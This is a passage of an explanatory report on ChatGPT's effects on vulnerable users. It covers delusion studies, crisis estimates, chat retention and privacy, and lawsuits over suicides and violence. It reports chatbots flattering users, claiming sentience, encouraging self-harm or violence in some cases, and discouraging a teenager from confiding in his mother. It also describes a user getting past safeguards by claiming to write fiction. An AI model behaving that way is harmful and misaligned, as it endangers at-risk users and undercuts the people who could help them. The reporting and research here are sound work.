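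GPT-4o remained unsafe for people with delusions after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the model had at times failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

### Conversations that became delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of whom came from a support group. The histories contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for 28 behaviours, and in a sample of 560 labels, its labels matched the human majority 78% of the time.

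About half the histories involved a supposed scientific breakthrough, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations tended to go on for more than twice as long. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who wanted to talk for hours may have been more likely to become romantic.

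The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. It did worse with 82 messages about violence, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. The paper reports in one place that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of these cases, but elsewhere gives 17%, perhaps confusing this with the share it discouraged.

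These figures come from conversations that went badly, so they can't show how common such conversations are. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers left out histories with no sign of delusions. The study had no comparison group, so some of the chatbot's behaviour, such as praising users' ideas, may be just as frequent in long conversations that harm nobody.

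*DelusionEval* used the same collection to test how newer models would have replied. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared in conversations that the researchers had picked for containing that behaviour. GPT-5.1 judged whether each behaviour was present.

| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
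| Romantic or personal bond | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63% of the relevant cases, compared with 25% for the original replies. But newer models didn't always do better. GPT-4o produced more delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 formed personal bonds about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

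Part of the fall between the first two columns is due to chance, because the researchers selected the worst replies and a model's second attempt will often be better. Memory and other features of the real ChatGPT may also have made the original replies worse. Comparing GPT-4o's second attempt with GPT-5.4 is therefore a fairer measure of progress, and it still shows a large improvement. Moore and colleagues couldn't show how the users would have responded to the better replies, since the next message in each test came from the original conversation. OpenAI and Google both helped to fund the work.

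### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

Press reports often call these cases "AI psychosis", which suggests that a chatbot made a healthy person ill. OpenAI has acknowledged failures to recognise delusions and to keep its safeguards working, which is not an admission that ChatGPT causes psychosis. An opinion piece in the trade press went further than this acknowledgement with the headline *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (Psychiatric Times, 2025).

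The opposing explanation is that ChatGPT has so many users that some would become psychotic even without it. OpenAI makes a version of this point, writing that symptoms and distress are "universally present in human societies". Delusions have also long featured the technology of their day. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Heavy use could also be an early symptom, since someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and has more time to use ChatGPT.

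By contrast, doctors have published evidence of possible harm, but so far it consists of individual cases. Moore and colleagues cite a report of one case, described as new-onset psychosis, and a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Neither can show what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

Third, chatbots may make an existing vulnerability worse, turning a passing odd idea into a delusion or making an episode last longer. This possibility currently has the best support. The chat histories show chatbots elaborating delusions over thousands of messages, and psychiatrists already think that uncritical agreement can strengthen such beliefs. But the link is still an inference from what chatbots wrote. To test it, researchers would need to follow people at risk from before they fell ill and compare those who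 used chatbots heavily with similar people who didn't.

OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the answer before improving its models, because a person who was already ill can still come to harm if a chatbot agrees that they are invincible.

### How many users are in crisis?

In October 2025 OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. For signs of suicidal planning or intent, the calculation is

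800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The share of messages in the first row includes both explicit and implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The three groups can't be added up, because some people belong to more than one. More people would be affected over a year than in any one week, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many more, because the same people may appear week after week.

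OpenAI identified these users with automated systems and warns that the numbers could change substantially as its methods improve. As with detecting rare cheating, even a low false positive rate can distort the count. If 1,000 in a million users were suicidal, a system that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would put the share at 0.13% instead of the true 0.10%. The system also can't count people who hide what they feel.

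By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. At the same rate, 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week. OpenAI's February and May updates gave no new estimates, so we can't tell whether the rate has changed.

The same post reported that the latest GPT-5 did much better than earlier models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the new version to 3 October. An automated grader checked replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and the scores below are the shares it found in line with OpenAI's rules.

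| Area | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, October version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose conversations likely to make its models fail, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of replies to suicidal users are bad. But OpenAI also wrote the rules and built the grader, and clinicians saw a smaller improvement. They found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o on suicide, 39% fewer on psychosis and mania, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. On the automated test for psychosis, failures fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%, even though the comparison was with the first GPT-5, which OpenAI considered better than GPT-4o. Some of the gap may be because the two tests used different conversations. The clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies.

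### Why these figures don't give a death rate

The figure of 1.2 million people in danger can't be used to estimate how many deaths ChatGPT caused. OpenAI's figures cover what people typed but not what they did next, and even a complete list of users who died by suicide wouldn't show how many would have lived if they hadn't used ChatGPT.

ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide even if it has no effect on anyone. If the yearly rate among 800 million people were 10 in 100,000, about 80,000 would die each year, or 1,500 a week. Some of them would have talked to ChatGPT while in despair. Individual cases can reveal dangerous replies and raise questions of liability, but counting deaths can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to them.

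The same problem applies to lives saved. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which some said it had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. They may be right, but the survey can't show what they would have done without Replika.

Estimating ChatGPT's effect on suicidal users would require comparing them with equally suicidal people who didn't use it. Those people are hard to find because users and non-users differ in age, isolation and access to care. Randomly giving suicidal people an unsafe chatbot would be unethical. OpenAI could learn something by giving a random half of users each new safeguard a few weeks before the rest, then comparing how many in each half contacted a crisis line. Comparing deaths would take far longer and require linking users' private conversations to their medical records.

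## What happens to what people tell ChatGPT?

OpenAI keeps an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it and, unless the user changes a setting, may use it to train later models. Contractors, police officers and the other side in a lawsuit can sometimes read it. As of late August 2026, the United States had no general legal protection for chatbot conversations like the protection for conversations with a therapist or lawyer.

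### What OpenAI keeps

A message goes to OpenAI's servers, where the model generates a reply, and OpenAI saves both in the user's account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets no time limit for saved chats. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI can keep a deleted chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if the company has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account.

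Archiving a chat doesn't delete it, and disconnecting an app doesn't delete the data ChatGPT used from it. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, the user has to delete the chat itself.

ChatGPT has separate settings for training and memory. Training changes the model's parameters, which affects everyone who uses that model. Deleting a chat afterwards can't undo what the model has learned from it. Memory affects only one person's chats. ChatGPT keeps notes such as "has a daughter with asthma" and adds them to the text the model receives in that person's later conversations. When OpenAI introduced these notes in 2024, deleting a chat didn't delete the notes from it, so users had to delete both.

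A setting called "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI uses a person's chats for training. It is on by default, according to Le Fil IA's *OpenAI emploie des centaines de prestataires qui lisent vos conversations avec ChatGPT* (2026), a machine-written news summary. Users can also start a temporary chat, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. The table gives the rules for personal accounts in 2026.

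| Kind of chat | How long OpenAI keeps it | Use for training | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default settings | Until the user deletes it | Yes | Can use and add notes |
| Ordinary, model improvement off | Until the user deletes it | No | Can use and add notes |
| Temporary | Up to 30 days | No | Can use old notes but adds none |

Users can also stop a temporary chat from using old notes. OpenAI leaves training off by default for business accounts, and the organisation can set how long to keep chats.

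### Who can read it

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. Le Fil IA reports that hundreds of contractors score conversations from one to seven, partly to reduce flattery. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) says the chats are anonymised, but that OpenAI acknowledges some sensitive information may remain. Users can still be identifiable without their names if they have described their job, town and divorce.

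Turning off model improvement should keep a chat away from these contractors, but not from the safety reviewers who can report a user to the police. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT for months that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty to charges that included stalking. The company wouldn't say how often it makes such reports.

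Governments can also demand data. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but only about one in ten million of its weekly users. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has let judicial authorities seek electronic evidence directly from providers in other member states, and Israel Hayom (2026) notes that this evidence includes chatbot logs.

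More often, the police find chats on a suspect's phone. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 parked cars agreed to a search. He had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could tell it was him. Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. That is a minimum, because police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect.

Two lawsuits accuse OpenAI of sharing more than users agreed to. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action over contractors' review of users' chats. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) describes a suit alleging that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' queries to Meta and Google. Neither report describes a ruling on the allegations. Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading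 real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that makes the company collecting the data responsible for informing users.

### The March 2023 fault and Italy's block

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and traced the fault to an open-source program it used to fetch stored data. It then found that the fault might also have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email and billing addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not the full numbers. The fault affected about 440 Italian users, according to Gupta in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*.

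Press reports of the fault led the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to investigate. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. On 11 April the Garante conditionally suspended the ban. OpenAI had to check users' ages, explain what it did with people's data, let them object to its use in training, and run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. On 25 April OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep new chats out of training. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

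In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It said the company had not reported the March 2023 data breach to it, had not shown a legal basis for training on personal data and had an inadequate privacy policy. It also said OpenAI had not checked users' ages or run a public information campaign as ordered.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under EU data protection law, one national authority leads the oversight of a company that operates across borders, usually the one in the country of its main European office. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin office on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before the fine.

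The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. The court replied that a regulator must have authority at the time it makes the final decision. Otherwise a judge would have to work out what kind of violation had occurred before knowing which authority could rule on it.

The court didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. More than three years after the fault, no court had decided whether OpenAI had handled it lawfully.

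### Samsung's code

Around the time of the Italian block, Samsung's semiconductor division allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, Korean media reported three leaks. Two employees had pasted in confidential source code for ChatGPT to correct or improve, and a third had submitted a transcript of an internal meeting for it to turn into minutes. Samsung first limited the length of prompts, then in May 2023 banned generative AI tools on company devices.

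The Samsung employees had sent the code to an outside company that could store it and train its models on it, and Samsung had no practical way to get it back. No hacking was involved, and no public evidence shows that the code reached another user.

### Shared chats in search engines

ChatGPT can turn a conversation into a web page that anyone with the link can open. In 2025 the sharing window also had a checkbox that let search engines find the page. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google was listing about 4,500 shared chats, some about mental health and relationships. People had ticked the box themselves, but many may have thought they were only sending a link to a friend.

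OpenAI removed the option within about a day and asked search engines to drop the pages. That ended the listings, but outsiders had already copied the chats. 404 Media later reported that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. It wanted chat logs to look for replies that reproduced its journalism, and feared OpenAI would delete evidence. On 13 May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order covered personal accounts but not the main business and university plans.

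OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the usual 30-day rule returned. The company still had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

The Times then asked for a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI objected that this would give the newspaper's lawyers and consultants access to private conversations. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, doubted that objection in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025): "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." The courts ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample with identifying details removed, and a judge upheld the order in January 2026. Most of the chats belonged to people with no connection to the case, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*.

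### Why a chatbot isn't like a therapist or a lawyer

American courts can usually demand any relevant evidence, including diaries and letters to friends. A privilege is an exception for communications within certain relationships, such as those with a lawyer or psychotherapist. These professionals have a duty of confidentiality and can lose their licence for breaking it. In February 2026 a federal judge ruled on whether attorney-client privilege covers exchanges with a chatbot, apparently the first such ruling in the country.

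Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to work out a possible defence. FBI agents seized 31 documents from these chats. In Rakoff (2026), *United States v. Heppner*, the judge set out three conditions for the privilege and found that the chats failed at least two:

1. The communication must be between a client and a lawyer. Claude isn't a lawyer.
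2. It must be confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected users' messages, trained on them and might disclose them to others, including the authorities.
3. Its purpose must be legal advice. Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use Claude, and Claude says it can't give formal legal advice. Rakoff considered this the closest of the three questions.

The chats didn't become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. He also lost any privilege over information from his lawyers that he typed into Claude. A separate rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit, but Rakoff held that it didn't apply because Heppner had acted on his own. A jury convicted him in May.

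Other courts have given more protection. The International Center for Law & Economics cites two rulings, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, that protected AI-assisted work by people representing themselves. Gil (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that a Texas court protected someone's consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the *Heppner* ruling left open what happens when a lawyer tells a client to use a chatbot, or when the chatbot isn't open to the public.

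All of these rulings concern legal disputes. They would not help someone who told ChatGPT about an affair or a drinking problem and later faced a custody case.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants conversations with AI to be protected like those with doctors and lawyers, because he argues that people now ask chatbots the same sensitive questions. Critics reply that a chatbot company has none of a professional's duties, and that people could hide ordinary evidence by routing it through a chatbot. Keeping chats from a court is also hard to justify while the company itself can read them and train on them.

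Against the Times, OpenAI stressed how private the conversations were. But in August 2026, in another privacy case, it argued that users had agreed to terms saying it might disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). Rakoff relied on similar terms to find that Heppner's chats weren't confidential.

### Do people disclose more over time?

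The donated histories in InVivoGPT suggest that people do give ChatGPT personal data. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to search the messages of 300 regular users for such data, and it found some in 35% of conversations. The most common kinds were locations, details about family and friends, health, business projects, and personal views and feelings. People gave personal data in more than half of their conversations about mental health, job searches and drafting emails.

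Early on, 60–70% of participants disclosed something personal in a given month. After GPT-4o came out, more than 90% did. Each person's disclosures also became more varied, rising from about 1.2 to 1.8 on a diversity index. If this is the standard Shannon index with natural logarithms, that is like going from about three equally common kinds of data to six.

Karnam and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of growing trust. But people who use ChatGPT more have more chances to disclose something. If each conversation has a 35% chance of containing personal data, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* conversations is

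1 − 0.65^*n*.

That gives 73% for three conversations a month and 92% for six, so doubling someone's use could produce most of the rise without any change in trust. More conversations would probably also increase the variety. The cause matters less for privacy, because OpenAI holds more information about each person either way.

Users also disclosed personal data in 26% of exchanges where ChatGPT used human-like language, compared with 20% of other exchanges. Warm replies may encourage people to confide, but confiding also makes ChatGPT more likely to reply with phrases like "I'm so sorry".

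### What is at stake in each use

At work, the main risk is to the employer's secrets. A business account keeps them out of training by default, but Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* warns that employers can read chats too. An employee who uses a work account to draft a cover letter to a competitor could therefore be exposed. Chats can also be used against the company. Felz and Seremetis (2026), in *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*, describe a Delaware ruling that a gaming company's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance to breach a $500 million acquisition agreement.

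In schools, the information people give ChatGPT is often about someone else. A teacher who pastes a pupil's marks and learning difficulties into a personal account sends them to OpenAI without the pupil's knowledge, and may break American law on education records. An account provided by the school is safer if its contract rules out training on the data. Removing names also helps, though a detailed report may still identify the pupil.

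Pupils also disclose a lot themselves. A boy known in court papers as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations, and the public record now includes a question he asked at about 14 because he hadn't understood something his father said.

People who want emotional support risk the most, because useful help may depend on details they would tell nobody else. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers certain organisations, such as hospitals and insurers, and doesn't generally apply to what people type into an ordinary chatbot. *AI's privacy tipping point*, an opinion article in The Hill, calls for a similar law for chatbots and says 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day.

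Encryption could protect such conversations without a new law, since a company can't hand over readable copies of messages it has no way to decrypt. OpenAI said in late 2025 that its long-term plans included encrypting messages on the user's own device. But its safety checks depend on reading conversations, and it still plans to let human reviewers see the most serious cases, so encryption would not hide those from OpenAI.

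## Who is liable for harm, and what safeguards does the law require?

As of 1 December 2026, American courts had not settled whether OpenAI is liable when a ChatGPT user dies by suicide. Families, former users and nine states have sued the company over harm to users. Lawmakers have written the first rules for chatbots, mostly about therapy, companionship and children, but few require a company to show that its chatbot is safe before releasing it.

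### The position in 2023

OpenAI's first terms of use left most of the risk with the user. The company offered ChatGPT "as is" and capped its liability to any person at $100 or the amount that person had paid in the past year, whichever was greater. Its usage rules prohibited using its models to diagnose or treat serious medical conditions. The minimum age was 13, but OpenAI did not check users' ages.

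Such terms give a company only limited protection. American minors can usually cancel contracts they have signed, and someone attacked by a user never agreed to the terms.

No American state had a law written for chatbots used for writing, study or emotional support. General law still applied, including the rules on negligence, defective products and misleading advertising. For example, courts used their ordinary powers to fine lawyers who cited invented cases in their filings. But it was unclear how the law on defective products would apply to chatbots.

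### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Within a few months he was telling it about suicidal thoughts, and in April 2025 he died by suicide. His parents found the conversations on his phone. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco.

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They say it also discouraged him from confiding in his mother and helped him draft a note. According to the parents, OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages, but the company did nothing. They say OpenAI could have cut the conversations off, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They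 argue that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam said, Courthouse News reports.

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges both a defective design and a failure to warn, each under negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the parents must show that OpenAI was careless. Under strict liability, they need only show that the product was defective and caused the harm, even if OpenAI was careful.

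OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but saying that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT hadn't caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, got round the safeguards by saying he was writing about a character, and found information about suicide elsewhere.

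Both sides could be largely right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still, in other replies, talk someone out of telling a parent. The number of referrals doesn't show whether those other replies did harm. Adam's excuse about a character also resembles the "fiction" requests that testers found models still helped with in 2026, even when the requests were plainly about the user.

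In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). One judge now handles the questions they share, but each family keeps its own claim. At a July hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families were still waiting for an answer in December.

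### The later suits

Most of the coordinated cases concern suicide or delusions. Seven were filed together in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) gives the ages of the people who died in five wrongful death cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so protections for teenagers would not have covered three of them.

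In October 2026 the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, filed a suit. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems. If so, OpenAI can't easily point to earlier suicidal thoughts, which is an important difference from the Raines' suit. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, but that doesn't prove ChatGPT was responsible.

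Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued the same week, alleging that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had made them psychotic. Both are recovering. In an earlier suit, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

Some plaintiffs are relatives of people whom a user killed, or were themselves a user's target.

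- The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself. They are also suing Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, Fortune (2025) reports.
- Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits after a school shooting in February 2026. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but didn't tell the authorities (Michigan Public (2026)).
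- A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a man plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, replying that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).
- A woman whose ex-boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to stalk her won a temporary order in April 2026 that kept his account locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

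A well-known precedent for a duty to warn dates from 1976, when California's highest court held that a therapist who learns that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Applying the same duty to a chatbot company would push it to read more conversations and report more users to the police, including some who were only venting or writing fiction.

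Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed doctor. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, alleges that it helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, call GPT-4o an unlicensed medical adviser and a "drug coach" (Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026)). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

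Licensing laws are written for human advisers, so a court would have to decide whether a company can practise medicine through a program. It would also have to distinguish general information, which any medical website gives, from advice about one person's treatment. ChatGPT can move from one to the other in a single conversation.

### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they are closer to a single repeated argument than to eight independent investigations.

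The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say it encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and supported delusions. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking, and collected children's data without proper consent or serious age checks.

The suits differ in some details. Montana also relies on its privacy law, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, and alleges that the chatbot encouraged minors to disclose personal information while sometimes discouraging them from telling their families (Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*). OpenAI says it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them.

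The states may have an easier task than the families. To win a deception claim, a state generally has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead consumers, and doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

More suits could follow. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers advertising, sycophancy, health data and the treatment of minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

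### Is a reply a product or speech?

Strict liability covers products, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia wasn't strictly liable to two people who became gravely ill after trusting it, because the information in a book, unlike its paper and binding, isn't a product.

The families want courts to treat ChatGPT more like a car than like that book. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT is a product and that it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

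Unlike a mushroom guide, which is the same for every reader, ChatGPT wrote each reply to Adam Raine in response to what he had just told it. The families also object to features of ChatGPT beyond its individual sentences, such as its tendency to agree and its failure to end a dangerous conversation. Still, the harm reached the user through words, so a rule making OpenAI liable for dangerous words might also affect novels and search engines.

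The leading ruling so far concerns another company, Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's free speech protections shielded the chatbot's output (Campbell, 2025, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*). The judge also found it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care, according to *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

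At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had wrongly linked to an embezzlement scheme. The court reasoned in part that, given ChatGPT's warnings, no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. That reasoning is less useful to OpenAI in the suicide cases, because a warning about factual errors doesn't cover the risk that ChatGPT may agree with a lonely teenager's worst thoughts.

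### Does the shield for online platforms apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but usually not Meta. The protection covers information from "another information content provider", so whether it applies to a chatbot's reply depends on who counts as the provider of that reply.

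Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply because OpenAI itself publishes ChatGPT's output. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the section, also thinks it doesn't protect companies whose AI writes the text. The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. According to an article in Daily Journal, however, people can be sued for defamation even though they also build their sentences from words they have met before.

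Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had yet ruled on the point. A federal court in California came close in March 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, think that if other courts follow the ruling, it could end Section 230's protection for advertising that a platform's own AI writes.

Companies have mostly avoided testing whether Section 230 protects them. OpenAI defeated Walters's lawsuit without invoking it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that companies avoid the test because one that can win on other grounds has no reason to risk a ruling that removes the protection for everyone.

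### How can anyone show that a chatbot caused a suicide?

Many American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier carelessness and the death. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had the person in its care or had caused a mental state in which the person couldn't resist the impulse. In California, the defendant's conduct generally must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one, so Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would not by themselves clear OpenAI.

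In cases about drugs and chemicals, plaintiffs often use statistics. If exposure makes a harm *R* times as likely, the probability that it caused the harm in a typical exposed person is roughly

(*R* − 1) / *R*.

If a drug triples a risk, the estimated probability that it caused a user's harm is 2/3, or 67%. If it raises the risk by half, the probability is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, so a plaintiff who relied on this calculation alone would need *R*, the factor by which the risk is multiplied, to be above 2. Nobody has a sound estimate of *R* for ChatGPT and suicide, because researchers haven't compared users with equally suicidal people who didn't use it.

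The families therefore rely on the conversations, which can be unusually detailed. A log can show that a person was hesitating, how ChatGPT replied, and that the person then changed a plan, but not what the person would have done after a better reply or what a friend said at school that day. Experts on both sides will probably interpret the same log differently.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

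### The new laws on therapy and companionship

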